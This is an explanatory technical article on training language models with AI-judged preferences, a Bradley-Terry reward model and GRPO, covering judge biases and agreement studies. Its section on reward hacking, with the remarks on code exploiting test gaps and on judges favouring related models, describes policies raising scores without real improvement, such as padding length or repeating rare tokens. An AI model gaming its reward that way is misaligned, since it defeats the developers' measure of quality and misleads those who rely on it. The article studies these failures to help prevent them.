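# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback with a Bradley-Terry reward model and GRPO

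## What the method is and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on preferences supplied by another AI model. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people supply the preferences. One form of RLAIF has three parts. First, for each of many prompts, an AI judge reads two answers and picks the better one. Second, a reward model learns from these choices to score any single answer, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Third, the language model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) adjusts the model to make answers that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. People still write the judge's instructions and choose the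 prompts, but they no longer label the pairs of answers.

### How a language model writes, and what reinforcement learning changes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Suppose a user has asked for a note to a neighbour and the note so far runs "Hi Maria, I hope you're". The model might give "well" a probability of 60 per cent and "doing" 30 per cent, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Because the pick is usually random, the same prompt can yield many different notes. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

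$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for the policy, which in reinforcement learning is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained.

Pretraining on a large body of text teaches a model to predict the next token, but this does not yet make it an assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore next train the pretrained model on example answers, which it learns to imitate token by token. This produces the supervised fine-tuned model, the usual starting point for reinforcement learning.

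In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number (the reward) and changes its policy to receive more. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that switches a heater on or off and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. It begins by switching at random and learns a sensible rule by trial and error. The problem has a simpler form with language models. The prompt is the situation, the whole answer counts as one action, and the model receives one reward when the answer is complete. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the model's previous answer. The policy also starts out competent, so training can make it much worse as well as better.

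Imitation raises the probability of a given answer, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, and training raises or lowers the probability of each based on a score for the whole answer. The reward doesn't have to be a smooth function of the model's parameters. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) note in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that this makes it possible to train on goals that concern a complete text and that ordinary fine-tuning handles badly.

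### Why open-ended answers need a learned reward

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running unit tests on code. This is called a verifiable reward. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a project on training open language models, whose checking function returns a fixed positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds proof checkers, database lookups and game outcomes as possible checks. It also notes that an answer can pass the check without being correct, as when code exploits gaps in its tests.

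A rule-based program cannot determine whether a note to a neighbour is friendly. If it counted the word "please", the policy would learn to repeat that word. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a robot that is to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to express the goal as a function of the robot's sensors, and a robot trained on a rough approximation could satisfy the formula without doing what the person wanted. The paper's solution relies on people's ability, in many cases, to recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor demonstrate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make the same point about text in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. They note that comparing two answers is much easier than writing the ideal one.

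Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every answer the policy writes, and comparisons alone don't provide one. Christiano and colleagues decided that having people supply these rewards throughout training would be too expensive, because their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they collected a limited set of comparisons, fitted a model to them, and used its scores as the reward. An AI judge weakens that objection because it can score answers continuously, and some methods take the reward directly from the judge. The pipeline described here still fits a Bradley-Terry model to the judge's comparisons and uses that model to score answers.

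### One prompt through the pipeline

A training run uses many prompts, such as "Write a short note asking my neighbour to keep her dog quiet at night," and processes each one the same way.

The supervised fine-tuned model writes two notes in response to the prompt. Note A contains a greeting, a mention that the barking starts around eleven and a question about whether the dog could sleep indoors. Note B contains a demand that the noise stop and a threat to complain. The judge receives the prompt, both notes and instructions on what counts as a better answer, and labels A as better. The prompt, notes and label form one preference pair.

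The fitting step trains a reward model on all the preference pairs. Developers usually build this model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it so that the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the gap between the scores of A and B, predicts how likely the judge is to choose A. The finished reward model can score a note that the judge has never evaluated, which is necessary because the basic pipeline does not use the judge again.

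In reinforcement learning, the policy starts as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model and generates a group of new answers to a prompt. The reward model scores each answer to that prompt. For a group of four, the scores might be 1.2, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.6. GRPO subtracts their mean, 0.2, from each score, leaving 1.0, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.8. Standard GRPO also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation to get the advantages. The update uses the advantages to change the policy's parameters slightly, making the first answer more probable and the last one less probable. The updated policy then answers more prompts, and the cycle repeats many times.

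In this stage, the policy learns what makes a good note only from the reward model's scores. If the judge tended to pick the longer note regardless of its content, the reward model would learn from the judge's labels to score longer notes higher, and the policy would learn to write them.

### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making that worse. Lambert describes policies that learn to write long, confident answers that score well but help no more than before, and policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model favours them. Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises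 its training examples and does worse on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward may score just as well on new prompts.

The common safeguard is to keep the policy near its starting point. Developers store a fixed copy of it, the reference model, which is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, and subtract a penalty for distance from that copy. With $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, training then aims at

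$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( \pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \right)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the natural logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, averaged over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If an answer is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, its logarithm is about 2.3, which is weighted in the average by the answer's probability under the policy. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the score, so a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

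The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. It is large for strings of rare tokens, which the reference model would almost never produce, but much smaller for a slightly more flattering note, which the reference model might well have written. Some developers drop the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a study of training on maths problems, omits it to encourage exploration, but the reward there comes from checking the answer, so there is no learned reward model to exploit.

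### Where the parts came from

The Bradley-Terry model originated outside language modeling. It estimates the strength of competitors from who beat whom, and assumes that relative strength determines the chance of winning. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s, and Elo chess ratings follow the same logic. The model suits any case in which people can choose between two things more easily than they can rank a long list.

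Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, brought the formula into modern reinforcement learning in 2017. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and said which looked better. Three processes ran at the same time: the system acted and learned from the predicted reward, people compared clips of its latest behaviour, and the reward predictor was retrained on the growing set of comparisons. The basic pipeline described above collects all its comparisons before reinforcement learning starts, so it gets no new labels as the policy's behaviour changes.

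From 2019, researchers applied the approach to language models. InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, established the recipe of supervised fine-tuning, a reward model trained on human comparisons, and reinforcement learning. In December of that year, *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, replaced some of the human labels with AI labels. An AI model used a short list of written principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness, so the reward model learned from both. The paper introduced the name RLAIF. Besides saving labour, the researchers wanted training aims that a person could read, which is impractical with tens of thousands of separate labels, and that could be changed without collecting new human labels.

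In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google tested the effect of using preference labels from an AI model instead of humans, which Constitutional AI had not isolated. For summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, they trained one reward model on human preferences and another on an AI model's preferences, then trained a policy against each.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), working mainly at the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm until then, trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to each question and uses their average score as the expected reward. It was first used in mathematics, with 64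 answers to each question. A learned reward model scored the answers, but it had not been trained on an AI judge's preferences. Shao and colleagues note that scoring answers relative to each other fits how reward models are usually trained, which is on comparisons between answers to the same question.

### Three parts that come apart

Developers do not have to use the three parts together. Lee and colleagues used AI labels with REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, and in one variant they dropped the reward model and had the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant of GRPO with no labels and no reward model. *Tulu 3* combined verifiable rewards with PPO instead of GRPO. None of the six works below combines an AI judge, a Bradley-Terry reward model and GRPO, so each applies directly to only part of the pipeline.

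| Work | Who labelled the preferences | What gave the reward | Training algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | People | Bradley-Terry reward model | A2C and TRPO, two algorithms older than PPO |
| Bai and colleagues | AI for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Reward model that learned from comparisons | Reinforcement learning, before GRPO existed |
| Lee and colleagues | AI, with human labels for comparison | Bradley-Terry reward model, or the judge directly | REINFORCE |
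| Shao and colleagues | No AI judge; training data for grading maths solutions | Learned reward model | GRPO |
| *Tulu 3*, final stage | Nobody | Program that checks the answer | PPO |
| *Reasoning Curriculum*, maths stage | Nobody | Check of the answer's correctness | DAPO, a variant of GRPO, without a KL penalty |

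## How an AI judge labels preferences

Every step in building preference pairs, from choosing prompts to converting the judge's output into a label, affects what the reward model learns. The judge also introduces errors.

### From a prompt to a label

A reward model learns only from the pairs in its training data, so the answers in those pairs should resemble the ones the policy will write. In Constitutional AI, the model that wrote the pairs was also the starting point for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues suspected that this helped, because the policy's answers early in training look like those the reward model has learned to score. Lee and colleagues instead relabelled existing collections, including one with 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries. People had already labelled these pairs, so the researchers could compare the judge's choices with human ones.

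The judge's prompt starts with a description of the task, sometimes followed by a few worked examples. The source text and the two answers come next, and the prompt ends with an unfinished line such as "Preferred Summary=". Lee and colleagues tried a basic description, in which they asked only which summary was better, and a detailed one, in which they defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like instructions for human annotators.

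The judge could now simply write "1" or "2". Its probabilities for the two tokens hold more information, so developers read off their logarithms, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}$$

If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability of 0.36, with the rest spread over other tokens, dividing each by their sum gives a soft label of 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. A hard label would be 1 and 0, the same as if the judge had given "1" all the probability.

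Judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore gave each pair to the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time, and averaged the results. If an answer gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its label is 0.75. They estimated that each label cost 6 cents, even with two calls per pair, compared with 67 cents for a human annotator.

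The judge can also reason before giving its verdict. Lee and colleagues first prompt the judge to explain which answer is better. In a second call, they append that explanation to the original prompt and read the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2".

Finally, developers may discard near-ties, as DeepSeek did when it labelled pairs for its reasoning model R1. This removes unreliable labels, but it also makes the judge look better by removing hard questions. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, for example, two AI judges agreed on 66 to 76 per cent of comparisons when a tie counted as a verdict, and on 82 to 91 per cent after excluding comparisons that either judge had called a tie. Discarding near-ties also leaves the reward model with few examples of small differences, although the answers it scores in GRPO, which one policy writes to the same prompt, may differ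 only slightly.

### Constitutional AI's written principles

Bai and colleagues started with 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and had a language model write another 140,335. For each prompt, the supervised fine-tuned model produced two answers. The judge received several solved examples, then a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one written principle and the two answers.

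The AI judge compared each pair of answers using one of 16 principles, chosen at random. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers found that using all 16 made the reward model more robust than using a single principle throughout. When trained policies became too accusatory, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

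Bai and colleagues used the rescaled probabilities of the two options as soft labels, which worked much better than hard labels. They attributed this to calibration. Among pairs where a calibrated judge gives one answer a 70 per cent probability of being better, that answer is better about 70 per cent of the time.

When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, its explanation usually ended by naming an option, so the probability of that option was near 1 even when the two were closely matched. The researchers therefore clamped the labels to between 40 and 60 per cent, so that 99 per cent became 60. This kept the direction of the judge's preference but discarded almost all information about its strength. A range of 20 to 80 per cent had helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more. Without any clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme answers.

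### The labelling experiments of 2023

Lee and colleagues measured how the prompt's wording affects label agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge's choice matches a human's. They used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task, with the large version of Google's PaLM 2 as the judge.

| Judge's prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Basic, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
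| Basic, with two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with eight worked examples | 69.8% | not reported | not reported |

Reasoning raised agreement by about one point with the basic prompt and by almost nothing with the detailed one. Worked examples helped only on harmlessness, and using eight lowered agreement on summaries by more than seven points. The researchers suggest that the judge already understood the other tasks and that the examples distracted it.

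They also sampled 16 explanations per pair and averaged the resulting labels. This lowered agreement from 78.0 to 76.2 per cent with slightly random sampling, and to 72.8 per cent with more random sampling. Agreement may have fallen because random sampling produces worse explanations than always taking the most probable token. But Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging five explanations on their own test questions.

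A written explanation doesn't guarantee that the judge has checked anything. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge rejected a summary for saying that the author's girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary had said the opposite.

The judge's size affected its agreement with human annotators far more than the prompt did. On summaries, the large PaLM 2 agreed with them on 78.0 per cent of pairs, the small one on 73.8 per cent and the extra-small one on 62.7 per cent. Human annotators had agreed with each other on 73 to 77 per cent of pairs in the same collection, so the large judge did roughly as well as a person. This comparison may favour the judge, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on summaries where the human annotator had been confident.

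### How well newer judges agree with people

By 2023, strong judges agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time on general chat, according to the overview of earlier work in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). Much newer models agree with people less often on harder material. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users submitted their own datasets and chose between two complete analyses, each with a report, code and charts. On 500 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user 66.2 per cent of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2 per cent.

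*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared AI judges with specialist physicians. The two groups generally agreed on which system was best but not on the order of the others. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. The judges also reported more lopsided wins than the specialists did. An overconfident judge produces soft labels near 0 or 1 for pairs that experts consider close.

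These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of one firm's product, two AI judges agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 and 0.55 for the judges and 0.48 between experts. The paper doesn't rate the judges above the experts, explaining that the experts' disagreement made their labels a noisy target.

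*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem on ratings of code summaries, commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program) and the readability of code. Studies of judges usually merge several human ratings into one, such as the median, and measure how closely the judge matches it. The median is less noisy than a single rating, so a judge compared with it has an advantage over a person compared with another person. The paper gave people the same advantage by comparing each human rater with the median of the others. In that comparison, the best judge from each of the three original studies did worse than a human rater overall.

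Some AI judges had appeared to beat people on the items that people disputed most. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that rater appeared to beat the others too. The effect came from selecting items on which the remaining raters disagreed. Replacing the original judges, such as GPT-4, with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results. The study used ratings of single items instead of preference pairs, but the same reasoning applies to label agreement. When people disagree about a pair, a mismatch with one human label is weak evidence that the judge was wrong.

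### Position and length

Lee and colleagues measured position bias by swapping the order of the two answers and checking how often the judge chose the same position again. The large PaLM 2 did so on 18 per cent of pairs, the small one on 21 per cent and the extra-small one on 56 per cent. In these cases the large judge nearly always chose the first answer, and the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second.

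Asking in both orders works well against this error. Let $d$ be the judge's log-odds in favour of answer A on its content, and let $b$ be the amount that the first position adds. If $b$ is the same in both orders, the averaged label for A is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(d + b) + \sigma(d - b)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This average is above 0.5 exactly when $d$ is positive, so it always favors the answer that the judge prefers on content. Position bias does move it closer to 0.5, however. With $d = 1$, the label is 0.73 without position bias and 0.55 with $b = 3$. If the judge chooses only by position, every pair gets a label of 0.5, which gives the reward model no information about which answer is better but doesn't bias it toward either one.

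Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders does not remove length bias, because any bonus for length goes to the same answer each time. Length bias is also harder to measure than position bias, since a longer answer may really be better. Sun and colleagues found that their judges favoured long reports less than users did, choosing the report with more pages in 57.6 per cent of comparisons, against 68.9 per cent for users. But the judges favoured signs of effort more than users did. They chose the analysis with more tool calls 67.9 per cent of the time, against 60.6 per cent for users.

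Because people also tend to prefer longer responses, a judge's bias toward length can increase its agreement with them and so go unnoticed. In Lee and colleagues' final evaluation, human raters preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to the supervised fine-tuned model's 71 per cent of the time, but only 59 per cent after a correction for length.

Developers can reduce the problem by balancing the data, so that the winning answers are on average no longer than the losing ones. The reward model then can't predict the winner from length alone. Balancing doesn't correct individual labels or address other surface features, such as headings or a confident tone.

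### Favouring related models

Judges can recognise and favour text they wrote. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that links this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. If so, judges would also favour text by similar models.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a version of this that arises through training. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then compared these students' answers. A student's leakage score is the amount by which its win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two students' teachers, divided by that average. For example, a student that wins 60 per cent of comparisons under its own teacher and 40 per cent under the other has an average of 50 per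 cent and a score of 20 per cent. The final figure is the average of the two students' scores.

Leakage was 23.6 per cent for students of GPT-4o and Gemini based on the small model Mistral-7B, but about zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends on the pair of models. It also weakened when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. Leakage fell to 8.9 per cent when the judge was a different model from the teacher's series, and to 2.8 per cent when the judge came from an older series by the same company.

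Those students imitated complete answers, whereas the judge in this pipeline supplies only labels. In a variant closer to this pipeline, Li and colleagues had the large models label pairs of answers and trained the students on the labels with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. Leakage in that variant was 5.2 per cent. Labels alone seem to transmit much less of a judge's preferences than imitation does, though this pipeline's separate reward model and GRPO might change the amount. The result also matters for evaluation, because a judge may overrate a policy trained on its own labels.

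Much of the leakage comes from style. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers while preserving their meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, neutralising the style cut leakage from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, and neutralising the format cut it to 9.8 per cent. A small classifier trained for the task identified the source of 82.4 per cent of the students' answers, but the judges identified their own students' answers at around chance, so telling a judge not to favour related models is unlikely to help much.

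On pairs with human labels, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred an answer from a related model than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 percentage points without any remedy, 18.3 with a prompt against bias, 15.6 with reasoning and 18.7 with paraphrased answers. The only large improvement, to 7.3, came from estimating the bias on a separate set of examples and correcting the judge's scores for it. The simplest precaution in the pipeline is to choose a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the answers, although that judge will still have biases of its own.

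### Answers the judge cannot check

When the judge can't determine whether a proof is correct or a treatment is safe, it has to rely on how convincing the text looks. Presenting the two answers in both orders and balancing their lengths doesn't make the judge better at assessing correctness or safety.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judges on proposals for AI safety research, whose value no program can check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion and a filter for confident answers raised agreement between researchers from 53 to 68 per cent. The final set contained only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, with estimated human agreement of 77 per cent. The best judge, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers'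 labels on 60 per cent of these pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models at long tasks.

With 92 pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models wrote little reasoning and had no web search. More effort might raise both figures. The result still shows that a model's skill at a task isn't a reliable sign of how well it judges that task.

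If a question has a known solution, developers can give that solution to the judge or replace the judge with a verifiable reward. For other questions, the main remedy is human expertise.

Adding more judges is a weaker substitute, because they may share the same mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites one study in which a panel of small judges from different families matched human judgments more closely than one large judge did. Later results are less encouraging. In the clinical evaluation, a panel's average correlation with the specialists was −0.067. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, a vote among eight judges was still less accurate than a single small model trained on human preferences.

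Agreement between AI judges can make labels seem more reliable than they are. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, a kappa of 0.60, but the two human annotators reached a kappa of only 0.17 with each other.

### Equal agreement, unequal damage

Label agreement measures how many errors a judge makes, but not whether those errors favour one kind of response. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 pairs of notes to a neighbour, and the longer note is better in 500 of them. Two judges each agree with the human label on 800 pairs. The first makes its errors at random, 100 where the longer note is better and 100 where the shorter one is, so it picks the longer note 500 times. The second makes all its errors where the shorter note is better, so it picks the longer note 700 times.

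Random errors weaken the preferences in the data without reversing them. If people prefer note A with probability $p$ and the judge flips a share $\varepsilon$ of labels at random, A wins with probability

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a 90 per cent preference shrinks to 74 per cent and an even split stays even. As long as the judge flips fewer than half the labels, the note that people prefer still wins more often, and collecting more pairs makes this easier to detect. Collecting more pairs from the second judge only makes its preference for longer notes clearer, and the reward model and the policy learn that preference.

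Sun and colleagues' three judges come close to a natural experiment for this comparison. Their agreement with users differed by only one percentage point, but their verdicts produced rankings of 12 models that correlated with the users' ranking to different degrees. The rank correlation was 0.643 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.538 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.455 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

A judge that disagrees with users isn't always wrong. In 37 of the 500 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Each judge chose the more correct one in 68 to 78 per cent of these pairs, while users did so in 40.5 per cent. The judges had decided which report was more correct, so this doesn't prove them right, but a developer who wanted accurate analyses might prefer their labels to the users'.

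The one experiment that tested how a difference in label agreement affects the trained policy had mixed results. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels with 76.1 per cent agreement and another on labels with 78.0 per cent. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59 per cent of the time, a large effect for a gap of about two points. But the second policy's reward model matched human choices less often than the first's, at 74.2 against 77.9 per cent.

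Developers can use the same human-labelled pairs to measure a judge's agreement with people and to look for the direction of its errors. For each feature they suspect of influencing the judge, such as length or a related author, they count how often the judge and the human annotators choose the answer that has more of it. In the notes example, this count would distinguish the two judges because people and the first judge each chose the longer note 500 times, while the second judge chose it 700 times.

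## Fitting the Bradley-Terry reward model

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other. Fitting the reward model means bringing these probabilities as close as possible to the judge's labels.

### The formula and the network

Bradley and Terry gave each competitor a positive strength and set its chance of winning equal to its share of the two competitors' combined strength. Writing the strength of answer A as $e^{r(A)}$, where $r(A)$ is its score, gives the form that reward models use:

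$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent.

The reward model has to predict an answer's strength from its text, because an answer in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison, and the answers that the policy will write later appear in none. By contrast, a statistician can estimate the strength of a sports team or a chatbot directly, because each is compared with others many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a public ranking of 130 models that averaged more than 26,000 comparisons each.

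In the usual design, which Lambert describes, the layer that outputs the score uses only the language model's internal representation of the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Liu, Shi and Sun note that if developers trained only this layer, the fit would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' representations. In practice, developers usually train the whole network. Unlike the judge, which had both answers in its prompt, the reward model processes each answer separately, and the two scores are combined only in the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

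Let $\Delta = r(A) - r(B)$ be the gap, and let $q$ be the judge's hard or soft label for A. The loss for one pair, and its gradient with respect to A's score, are

$$L = -q \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - q) \ln \sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(A)} = \sigma(\Delta) - q$$

The gradient for B's score has the same size and the opposite sign. Suppose the reward model gives note A a score of 2.0 and note B a score of 0.5. The gap of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 that A wins. If the judge's hard label favours A, the loss is 0.20 and the gradient has size 0.18, so the update raises A's score a little and lowers B's. If the label favours B, the loss is 1.70 and the gradient has size 0.82, more than four times as large.

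### How far labels push scores apart

A soft label gives the gap a target. The gradient is zero when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$, which happens at

$$\Delta = \ln \frac{q}{1 - q}$$

For a soft label of 0.6, this gap is 0.41. The gap in the example above is 1.5, so training on that label would push the two scores closer together, even though the label favours A.

A hard label has no such target, because no finite gap brings the gradient to zero. At a gap of 5 the gradient is still 0.007 and still pushes the scores apart. If the judge always prefers the politer answer and gives hard labels, the reward model can keep reducing its loss by widening the gaps, even after it ranks every pair correctly. Inconsistent labels limit this widening. If the judge chose the politer answer in six of ten similar pairs, and the reward model gave all ten the same gap, the loss would be lowest at a gap of 0.41, the same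 as with a soft label of 0.6.

When Bai and colleagues clamped the labels in Constitutional AI, they therefore reduced the target gap between the two responses' scores. A label of 99 per cent corresponds to a gap of 4.60. Their first limit, 80 per cent, reduced that to 1.39, and the final limit of 60 per cent reduced it to 0.41.

Another restraint is to train for only one pass through the data, which Lambert gives as standard practice, though it isn't a firm rule. In *RewardBench 2*, a study of how to test reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many Bradley-Terry models with different settings, and eight of the 18 best had gone through the data twice.

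Lopsided pairs also make the size of the score gap hard to estimate. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the gap by 0.04, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the gap by 0.70, so a small error in the estimated probability becomes a large error in the estimated gap. Sun, Shen and Ton conclude that the two answers in a pair should be fairly close in quality. This is a reason to keep some of the near-ties that developers often discard, provided that soft labels record how close they were.

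### Scores have no fixed zero

Adding 100 to the scores of both notes leaves the gap at 1.5 and the probability at 0.82. A model that scores the notes 2.0 and 0.5 therefore fits the labels as well as one that scores them 102.0 and 100.5. Since each comparison involves a single prompt, the constant could differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. So a score of 2.0 for a note to a neighbour and 1.0 for a poem doesn't mean the note is the better piece of writing.

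*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best Bradley-Terry model gave the answers in one benchmark scores between −33.50 and 2.65. A developer can use such scores to pick the best of ten answers to a prompt, but not to discard every answer below a fixed score. GRPO avoids this problem by subtracting the mean score of a group of answers to the same prompt, which removes any constant the scores share.

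Drifting scores can still cause problems. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted Bradley-Terry models without labels from people or a judge. They cut web pages about mathematics in two and treated the real continuation of each passage as better than continuations taken from other passages. Because these labels are noisy, they worried that training would inflate the scores and produce overconfident gaps between them. They therefore added a penalty on the square of each score, which keeps scores near zero.

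Fan and colleagues tested the penalty's effect with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. On school maths problems, accuracy with the penalty rose as N grew and then levelled off. Without the penalty, accuracy peaked at a small N and eventually fell below that of picking an answer at random. Their study shares two of this pipeline's three parts, because they also used their reward models in GRPO, but they measured the penalty's effect only on benchmarks and in best-of-N sampling.

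Comparing answers to different prompts would link the separate scales. Sun, Shen and Ton tried this, though their reason was that such pairs tend to differ more in quality and are therefore easier to label correctly. In their simulations, these comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons within one prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. Their labels came from an existing reward model, which can score any answer to any prompt. It is less clear how a judge should compare a good poem written for one prompt with a mediocre note written for another.

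### Random errors shrink gaps, and biases move them

Random errors and biases in the judge's labels affect the fitted scores differently.

In the previous section's example, flipping 20 per cent of the labels at random turned a 90 per cent preference for note A into 74 per cent. This reduces the fitted gap from 2.20 to 1.05, so note A still has the higher score. Large gaps shrink the most, because with this flip rate no answer can win more than 80 per cent of its comparisons, which limits the fitted gap to 1.39. Position bias has a similar effect once the judge has considered both orders. The soft label of 0.55 in the earlier example corresponds to a gap of 0.20 instead of 1.0.

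Now suppose the judge's errors come from a preference for length, which adds 0.8 to the longer note's score. People slightly prefer the shorter of two notes, so the true score gap for the longer one is −0.5 and it should win 38 per cent of the time. The length bonus raises the gap to +0.3, so the judge picks the longer note 57 per cent of the time. The reward model fits this mistaken preference as readily as a correct one.

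A bonus of 0.8 reverses the order only when the shorter answer is better by less than 0.8. If most training pairs contain one clearly better answer, the bonus will rarely change a label, and label agreement will look good. The answers in a GRPO group may be much closer in quality, so the same bonus could decide their order far more often.

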